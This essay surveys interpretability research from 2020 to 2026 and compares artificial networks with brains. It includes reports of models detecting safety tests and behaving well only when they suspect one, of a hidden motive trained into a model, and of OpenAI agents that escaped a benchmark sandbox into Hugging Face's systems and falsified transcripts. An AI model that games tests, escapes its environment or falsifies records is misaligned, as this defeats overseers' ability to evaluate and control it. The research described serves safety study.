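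*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model has to answer 0 or 1 and its internal state contains the correct answer. The model scores each option and chooses the one with the higher score. The score for 0 is always 0, and the score for 1 is the correct answer minus 2, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though a probe could read the correct answer from its internal state every time.

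Researchers can test whether a system uses some information by removing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This kind of test can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, which suggests that the region produces the song. But if the region is permanently destroyed, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect does not show what the region itself contributes.

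Artificial networks can also compensate for damage. When researchers remove an attention head, which computes one of a transformer's weighted averages, later parts of the network may partly make up for the loss. How much they do so varies with the input. The change in the output then reflects both the head's removal and this compensation.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what operation they think a part performs, and to predict what should change and what should stay the same when they disturb it. If only Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor, damaging it should not affect any other program. If the transistor helps to shift digits, the damage should affect every program that relies on that operation. Testing a fourth game that relies on it would be enough to decide between the two ideas.

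## Opening trained networks: interpretability from 2020 to 2026

AI researchers can read every weight in a trained network and record what every unit does, yet for decades the conventional wisdom was that such networks were inscrutable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier efforts to look inside networks. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published evidence that early layers of AlexNet detected edges and deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Researchers who inspected text networks by hand soon found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Most of this work described units one at a time, whereas Olah wanted to know how they work together.

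### A car detector in InceptionV1

Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. To find out what a unit responds to, they used feature visualization, which keeps the trained weights fixed and uses backpropagation to change the picture. The program starts with random pixels, calculates how making each one slightly lighter or darker would change the unit's activity, adjusts the pixels to raise that activity, and repeats. The result might be a field of dog snouts for one unit and a pattern of arcs for another. The team also looked up which real photographs activated each unit most.

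Ten units in an early layer responded to curves, each at a different angle. The researchers tested them much as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells in the cat's visual cortex, by drawing curves, turning them a little at a time and measuring the response. They then worked out from the weights how the curve detectors combine simpler line detectors. In 2021 they wrote weights by hand that produced similar curve detectors, showing that they could rebuild this small part of the network from their explanation alone.

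In a later layer of InceptionV1, one unit detects cars, with strong input from units that detect car windows, car bodies and wheels. Its filter for the window detector has positive weights at the top and negative ones at the bottom, and its filter for the wheel detector has the reverse, so the unit responds to windows above wheels. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues called a group of connected features like this a circuit. This circuit explains the car unit at Marr's algorithmic level and leads to a testable prediction that a car lying on its roof should excite the unit less.

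### Three features in two units

Many units in InceptionV1 did not correspond to any single feature. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no unit in the last layer had a clear meaning. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They make circuits harder to trace, because a strong weight from the cat-and-car unit to a later one could be there to pass on information about cats, cars or both.

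*Zoom In* also showed that the car detector's output spreads, in the next layer, across several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog units, from which later layers could recover it. This idea became the superposition hypothesis, under which a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping unrelated ones.

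Two units are enough to show how it could work. Suppose their activity can be negative and they have to store three features, "car", "dog" and "rain". Each feature gets its own pattern across the two units: (1, 0) for car, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. On a graph, these are three arrows pointing as far apart as possible. If several features are present, their patterns add up. To read a feature back, a later unit multiplies each activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the results and turns any negative sum into zero.

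| What is in the picture | Activity of the two units | Car | Dog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car, dog and rain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. They are too weak when two are present, and when all three are, the information is lost. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000, so the network can represent an extra feature with very little error. But anyone who watches a single unit will be confused, because the first unit goes up for cars and down for both dogs and rain.

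In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that superposition can happen. They trained tiny networks to store more features than they had units, and the networks arranged rare features in triangles, pentagons and other shapes. If superposition is common in large networks, studying single units won't work, and researchers first have to separate the features.

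### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for separating features is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It works like this:

1. Researchers run a language model on a lot of text and save the activity of one layer for each token, as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns each list into a much longer one, with one number per candidate feature. Each number is a weighted sum of the original activities, with negative sums set to zero.
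3. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed pattern for each feature. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's number and adds up the results, in an attempt to rebuild the original list.
4. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt list and the original. It also penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so that most numbers in the long list are zero.
5. Researchers look at the text that activates each feature and give it a name.

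In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would learn the three patterns. Given the activity (1, 0), its encoder would output 1 for car and 0 for the others, and its decoder would rebuild (1, 0) exactly. Given the activity for a car and a dog together, the encoder would output 0.5 for each, and the decoder would rebuild (0.25, 0.43), half the original strength.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers forced this feature to stay highly active, the model described itself as the bridge. Nobody can name millions of features by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language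 models to write the descriptions and score them.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activity leaves out some information the model uses. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced the original activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. An explanation based on these features therefore describes a noticeably weaker model, and it is hard to know whether the behaviour that matters depends on the missing information.

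Sparse autoencoders may also find features that are not the network's own. Barez and colleagues list instability among the method's known failures, because an autoencoder that starts from different random weights finds different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders differing only in their starting weights shared about 30% of their features. Sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks with random weights.

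### Planning a rhyme

In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, a method for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's ordinary units, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They run it on a single prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and discard the weak connections. The remaining connections form a diagram with arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. The diagram labels whatever the substitute fails to reproduce as unexplained error. Because the diagram describes the substitute, researchers check it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

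Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave the model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A program that writes one token at a time could improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme, and the researchers expected to find something like that.

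Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Arrows led from these features to the features behind the words in between. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The model was therefore choosing the last word first and writing the line to reach it, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

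The same study found how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The graph explains the addition at the algorithmic level, which the list of multiplications could not do.

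These are among the best explanations anyone has of behaviour in a commercial language model, but the researchers acknowledged that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs show which earlier words the model drew on but not why it attended to them. A person needed several hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent writing software may produce many thousands of words.

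### Two laboratories change direction

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that the team spent the first half of the year trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, and learned little. Then it began to ask what the autoencoders were useful for. They helped suggest explanations that nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, much simpler tools such as probes did better.

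Nanda was most impressed by a result from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but remarked in over 80% of them that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on phrases such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and took the difference as a direction representing the suspicion of being tested. When they pushed the model's activity away from such directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Random directions had no such effect, so the perfect score had depended partly on the model's recognising the test. In Nanda's view, the pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this finding.

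On 1 December 2025 the team announced its new approach in a post by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and wanted to measure its progress on tasks that today's models can do. Nanda lets researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks, after which they should find an objective test of whether they have learned anything.

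Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become more urgent. The easiest way to monitor a model has been to read the reasoning it writes before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

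In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, outside investigators had to reconstruct events from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those that METR examined. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. Nobody could question the main model afterwards because OpenAI had not kept it available.

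The ambitious programme still has supporters, and Barez and colleagues count it among six current orientations in the field. Both teams changed priorities partly because of what they judged urgent, so their decisions are weaker evidence about what is possible. But they had more staff, computing power and access to leading models than almost anyone else attempting full reverse-engineering, and neither achieved it.

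### Turning activity into text

The tools that Lindsey now finds most promising translate a model's activity into words. An early method, *LatentQA*, trains one language model to answer questions about another's activity, which requires examples for which researchers already know the right answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need such examples. It trains two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activity at one token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity closely matches the original, on the theory that the paragraphs must then contain the information in the activity.

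The match is good but incomplete. If always guessing the average activity gives an error of 1, the trained pairs have an error of 0.2 to 0.4. The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. It stays readable mainly because the copies begin by learning to write and use ordinary summaries. The researchers worried that the two copies might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second copy could rebuild the activity almost as well, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

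When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rabbit experiment on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the text for the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the second copy convert both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house", though sometimes clumsily.

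The method also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned that language well before the model used it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

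However, many details in the texts are false. One text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it, and others named specific sources that did not appear in a passage on Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the prompts and found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. This check only works for claims about the prompt. The most interesting claims are about what the model was "thinking", which nobody can check directly, so their error rate is unknown.

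The evidence for those claims is indirect. The texts suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of trials that tempted it to take destructive actions while coding, although it never said so in those trials. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The researchers flagged a whole transcript if the text for any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test, so a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The gap between tests and ordinary use is larger than that, and it narrowed when the tests were made more realistic, as we would expect if the texts reflected something real in the model.

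In another trial, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in only 12 to 15% of attempts with the texts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

Each text is hundreds of tokens long, so the method required too much computation for large-scale monitoring when it appeared in May. The Jacobian lens, which requires less, uses calculus to estimate how activity in a middle layer affects later output, and lists the words that the activity makes more likely. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. By December, Anthropic was monitoring models in use with systems based on tools that translate activity into text, though Lindsey does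 not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### The case against superposition

While the large laboratories were giving up on full reverse-engineering, Cammarata, who had helped start that work and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, decided that its main obstacle, superposition, had been a mistake. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew the example that had introduced the idea, which involved a car detector and a set of dog units. If the network had been storing "car" among the dog units, something in a later layer should read the combination back out, but nothing does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

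In this account, the last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret for a different reason. The original design trained its deep layers badly, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same photographs, but with design improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret.

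Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which comes closer to a direct test of superposition. If superposition is right, a network that is short of units should combine unrelated things in the same unit, but the small networks combined related ones. A single unit in a small network would cover many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate units for specific cars. This result is also a reason to be careful with the toy models of 2022. Their artificial features were unrelated, so a network short of units had no related ones to merge.

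Some units still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata thinks most of them developed these responses during training, with new ones growing out of earlier ones, and calls this recursive generalization. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained unit would think it detected two unrelated things.

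Language models gave similar results. Each neuron, meaning a unit in the network, has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its activity. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The larger Kimi K3 looked much the same. If that is right, researchers can study a model's own units without a sparse autoencoder and the information it loses. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while his company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

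### Why 90% and 1.7% are not comparable

In 2023, an earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only about 1.7% of units interpretable. The two figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

In 2023 the researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each unit in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the unit's activity on other text, and the researchers scored its predictions against the real activity. When the test included the text that activated each unit most strongly, 1.7% of units scored at least 0.7 out of 1. On randomly chosen text alone, 0.2% did. A unit could score low because it responded to several different things, but also because GPT-4 missed the pattern or was poor at predicting numbers.

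The 90% figure relies on judging whether the things that excite a pole belong together, which depends on what counts as one thing and how much weak activity to include. For example, one unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it responds to either one thing or several related things, depending on whether weak activity counts. Cammarata acknowledges all this and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. In small samples examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

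Counting poles instead of units also raises the figure. A unit that goes up for cars and down for dogs has two tidy poles, though researchers in 2020 might have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles are tidy and a unit's two poles are independent, only 81% of units have two tidy poles, and those two poles may still be unrelated.

The models are also separated by six years of engineering. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 90% probably reflects a real difference between the models, some comes from better tools, and some comes from an easier question. Separating these effects would require applying the same test to both models.

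### Putting single units to use

Goodfire's companion study, summarised in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), offers evidence that relies less on judgement. The researchers studied models that send each token through only a few of many groups of units. When they set the weakest 92% of unit activity to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. By the 2020 scaling law, training a model with a little over half as much computation would raise its loss by about the same amount. So a small share of the units accounts for most of the model's performance on any one token, and there is much less to explain than the model's size suggests. Automatically written descriptions of the units also predicted when those units would be active.

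In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An active unit in a transformer adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the unit's activity, to the token's list of numbers. They reported that a unit rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once.

They also compared single units with trained tools, as Nanda's team had done with sparse autoencoders. Units chosen for what they respond to detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. The units helped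 show that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A test that only asks the model questions could easily miss this.

### From legible units to explained behaviour

The numbers for large models are early. Henry notes that Cammarata calls them "preliminary audits" and calls the diagram for a model with trillions of weights "a hand-picked slice". The numbers may also depend on the text the researchers used. In 2021 a group studying BERT found a unit that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared when they switched datasets.

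testingthewaters makes this the main objection to Goodfire's work. People want interpretability chiefly for the cases where a model does something new and unwelcome, so a description that fits ordinary text is of limited use. The post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

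Even a correct description of a unit or feature may not reveal what it does in a particular case. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and make the model more likely to write it. Both activate when the model is asked for the colour of grass, but only one of them changes the answer, to "red", when suppressed. The other deals with the number codes for colours on web pages. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.45 from the usual descriptions. It scored 0.36, still closer to guessing than to perfect, when it was also told which later features each one feeds into.

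Each transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a switch, which makes it easier to understand than any unit in a language model, but understanding the transistors was not enough to explain how the chip ran Donkey Kong. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million units of the kind that Cammarata studied, as well as attention heads. Google DeepMind's team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most now, that of large models working as agents through long chains of reasoning. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run experiments on units and circuits at very large scale. If the units are as clean as the audits suggest, those agents will at least start with reliable parts, which nobody thought were available in 2020.

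## Are artificial networks easier to understand than brains?

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages of studying an artificial network instead of a brain. Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience, but is sometimes struck by how much easier interpretability research seems by comparison. All six advantages are real, but most researchers cannot use them on the leading language models, and brains may be easier to study in other ways.

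### Olah's six advantages

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network while it processes millions of pictures. The recordings contain no noise, and researchers can return to the same, unchanged units to run a test they forgot. In an animal, neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons, and only for a limited time. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, noted that the number of neurons researchers could record at once, pulse by pulse, doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would take more than a century to reach the million or more neurons in the circuits that control complex behaviour in mammals.

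Researchers also know every connection in an artificial network and its exact strength, which is missing from a connectome, the map of a brain's connections. No hidden chemistry can change what a unit in the network computes.

Shared weights reduce the work of understanding a network. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, even on a generous definition of "early", because a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position. At an hour per unit, one person could study them all in six months, whereas 150 million neurons would take 75,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since many cells in the visual cortex probably do the same job at different positions, and studying a sample might be enough. But these cells are not exact copies, so neuroscientists have to check how far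 a finding about one applies to others.

A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, a parting in the fur or a watermark that happens to appear on dog pictures. Feature visualization helps researchers tell which, because it builds a picture by adding only what raises the unit's activity. The method usually needs extra constraints to produce a recognisable picture, and these can influence what appears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimising pictures to excite a network that models a real neuron, but the pictures may contain features that excite only the model.

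Artificial networks are also easy to alter. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues removed trees or windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off some of its units. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. Neuroscientists can turn neurons on and off with light, but they cannot set a brain's connections one by one to chosen values.

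The last advantage is that researchers can all study the same network. Olah and colleagues all know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah can recognise some of the network's units from pictures that other researchers post. If a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, nobody else can examine it, and the neuroscientist soon loses access to it too, when the probe comes out or the animal dies.

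### Closed models with trillions of weights

InceptionV1 was small and public, and it stayed the same for years. Leading language models are much larger, though researchers at the companies that own them can still record, read and change everything inside them. Recording the 1.6 million units of Qwen3-32B on a million tokens produces 1.6 trillion numbers, and the largest models have far more weights.

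A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, so its units don't have to be studied separately at each one. But studying 1.6 million distinct units for an hour each would still take one person 800 years of full-time work, so software has to do most of the analysis. Optimised inputs are less useful for text than for images because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, so researchers mostly look for real passages that activate a unit.

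Having a shared specimen is the advantage that has weakened most. Companies replace their models every few months, and findings about individual units in one model do not carry over directly to the next. Sometimes the old model is gone, as investigators found after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. With a closed model, researchers outside the company have none of the six advantages. They can only observe its behaviour, like someone trying to work out the wiring of Braitenberg's carts. With open models such as Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, everyone still has most of the advantages.

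Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Gao and Ganguli pointed this out about neural networks in 2015, and Jonas and Kording later found the same with the computer chip.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think this is partly because interpretability researchers have concentrated on the implementational level. To understand deception in a language model, for example, researchers need to find the units involved, learn how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and decide what should count as a lie by a machine. Olah's advantages help most with finding the units and hardly at all with defining a lie.

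### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to explain why a trained network might be hard to understand even with perfect access to it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Go has no such short list of rules. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 100^800, or 10^1600, reasonable games. A fact that rules out half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

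How much a short list of rules can capture depends on how quickly extra rules stop being useful. If each rule is worth half as much as the one before, the first ten provide 99.9% of the value of the whole list. But if the second rule is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on for a million rules, the first ten provide only 20% of the total value and the first thousand 52%. Lillicrap and Kording believe that Go has a long tail of this kind, so any short list of rules leaves out a lot of what a strong player knows.

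Recognising objects may depend on a great many specific facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of this follows from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, know many such things about each, and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that performs as well as a person must get this information from the world and store it.

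By 2019, engineers trying to shrink networks that classify ImageNet photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Printed 500 to a page, those numbers would still fill 200 pages, and reading them would not tell anyone how the network recognises a cat. This limit reflects the methods available at the time and doesn't prove that a shorter description is impossible. Lillicrap and Kording cite one possible exception to it.

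If they are right, the recipe is the part that people can understand, and this favours artificial networks, whose recipe engineers already know.

### Can we understand what we cannot compress?

A telephone directory is hard to compress because it lists thousands of unrelated facts, but it is easy to understand because it lists them all in the same way. If a network stores facts about balloons, clowns and cats in a uniform way, a person could understand the method without learning all the facts. The 2026 finding that most units in some language models have one main function is encouraging. A network that plays Go may be harder to understand, because the value of a move can depend on stones all over the board.

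Gao and Ganguli also had a less demanding standard of understanding than Lillicrap and Kording. They took it from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought we understand a theory when we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how water will flow without fully calculating its motion. For brains, Gao and Ganguli wanted simple models at different levels of detail, each predicting important aspects of behaviour. Moving between these models would show which biological details matter. By this standard, engineers already understand one thing about language models, since they can use the scaling law to predict a model's loss before training it.

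Some evidence suggested that simple descriptions of brains exist. In many experiments, a few underlying patterns accounted for most of the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons. Gao and Ganguli worked out why this might happen. Suppose a monkey reaches in various directions, and its neural activity changes noticeably with every 45 degrees of direction and every tenth of a second. A full circle contains eight of these steps, and a reach lasting 0.6 seconds contains six. The activity can then show at most about 8 × 6 = 48 clearly different patterns, however many neurons the researchers record.

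They called this limit the neuronal task complexity, and recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported their explanation. This helps neuroscientists, because the number of neurons they need to record grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so squaring the limit only doubles the number of neurons. But the simplicity may come from the task instead of the brain, since neurons have little opportunity to do anything complicated when the monkey only reaches. That would fit Lillicrap and Kording's view that simple descriptions work where the world is simple.

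Lillicrap and Kording also contrast brains with gases. Temperature and pressure can summarise the motion of a gas's atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of what happened to them. Each neuron, however, may be unique and may carry traces of events since the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model could predict something useful, such as eye movements, but they deny that a compact model could itself recognise everything a person can.

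That seems right, but it only means that a compact explanation wouldn't be enough to rebuild the system. Someone who wants to know whether a language model plans its rhymes, or whether it suspects that it is being tested, doesn't need an explanation that complete. Incompressible knowledge also doesn't make either kind of system easier to understand than the other, because people and language models both have to store a great deal about the world.

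### Rhythm in one line of Python

In 2020, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that the brain's mechanisms may be hopelessly tangled while the useful things they do are simple enough to program. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine about as broadly capable as a person.

One of Byrnes's examples of a tangled mechanism is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in 1996. It did something that hardly seems possible with only 37 logic gates. It relied on electrical side effects that a designer would have avoided, so it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Evolution could use side effects of neurons in the same way, and Byrnes suggests that even the springiness of a dendrite might contribute to the brain's computation. An artificial network can't work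 this way, because its units have no physical side effects that could influence the calculation.

The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters has a very complicated mechanism, but its output is a rhythm. Byrnes says of rhythms, "I can do that in one line of Python". Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit is useful, there should be an understandable reason why, and a program that does the same thing.

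Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain, which in this account mainly learns to predict and to choose actions that bring reward. Instincts may be much messier. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, with no tidy explanation. Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. A commenter objected that "principles" here means algorithms for the human but every molecular detail for the worm. Byrnes clarified that a particular behaviour of a worm can be understood, but not every way its nervous system helps it survive and reproduce.

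Object recognition is a difficult case for this argument because it is useful, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of no way to write a program for it directly. Byrnes could answer that the simple part is learning to recognise objects. But then the argument applies to understanding a brain's recipe for learning, and hardly to understanding what an adult brain has learned. The same is true of artificial networks. Training keeps whatever lowers the error on average, so a trained network may well contain rules that help with 500 kinds of text and hurt with 499 others.

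### The busy beaver and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes gave two more examples of simple things with no known explanation, and people have since solved both. The first was the fifth busy beaver number, which is the longest that a Turing machine with five internal states can run before it stops, leaving out machines that never stop. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer.

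In 2024, a group of mostly amateur researchers proved that the fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870 steps, using a computer-checked proof (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). This required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. For most of those that don't, the researchers could show this without following every step. They found a set of situations that includes every situation the machine will ever reach, contains no stopping point and has no way out. This is the kind of coarse description that Gao and Ganguli wanted, since it ignores most of what the machine does but still shows that it never stops. One method of this type could settle more than 99.87% of the machines, not counting those that simply loop.

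Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. The sixth busy beaver number is still unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires solving a hard problem in number theory.

The other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people find the proof almost unreadable.

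*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted making the proof long partly as a joke, and that Anthropic researchers and Claude cut it to about 76,000 lines within a week. The first description anyone finds can therefore be hundreds of times longer than necessary, so the 100,000 numbers in a compressed image network may also be more than are needed.

Mathematicians are now trying to explain the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises it in three sentences and a map of 14 components, and identifies the one estimate that contains most of the difficulty. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), does not yet prove the central inequality. Holtz's short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), also leaves one bound unproved. Mathematicians may well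 succeed, since experts have already explained an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

These results weaken Byrnes's examples more than the argument. Byrnes had already assumed that the Riemann hypothesis probably had an explanation, and needed only the claim that some mechanisms are inscrutable in practice. The fact that nobody has explained something yet is now weaker evidence that it is inscrutable. But people can have a correct answer long before anyone understands it, and the idea that useful functions are simpler than their mechanisms never depended on either example. Both puzzles were also exact questions whose answers a computer could check, while nobody has stated "how does this brain area work?" or the equivalent question about a language model so precisely.

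### Why brains might be easier

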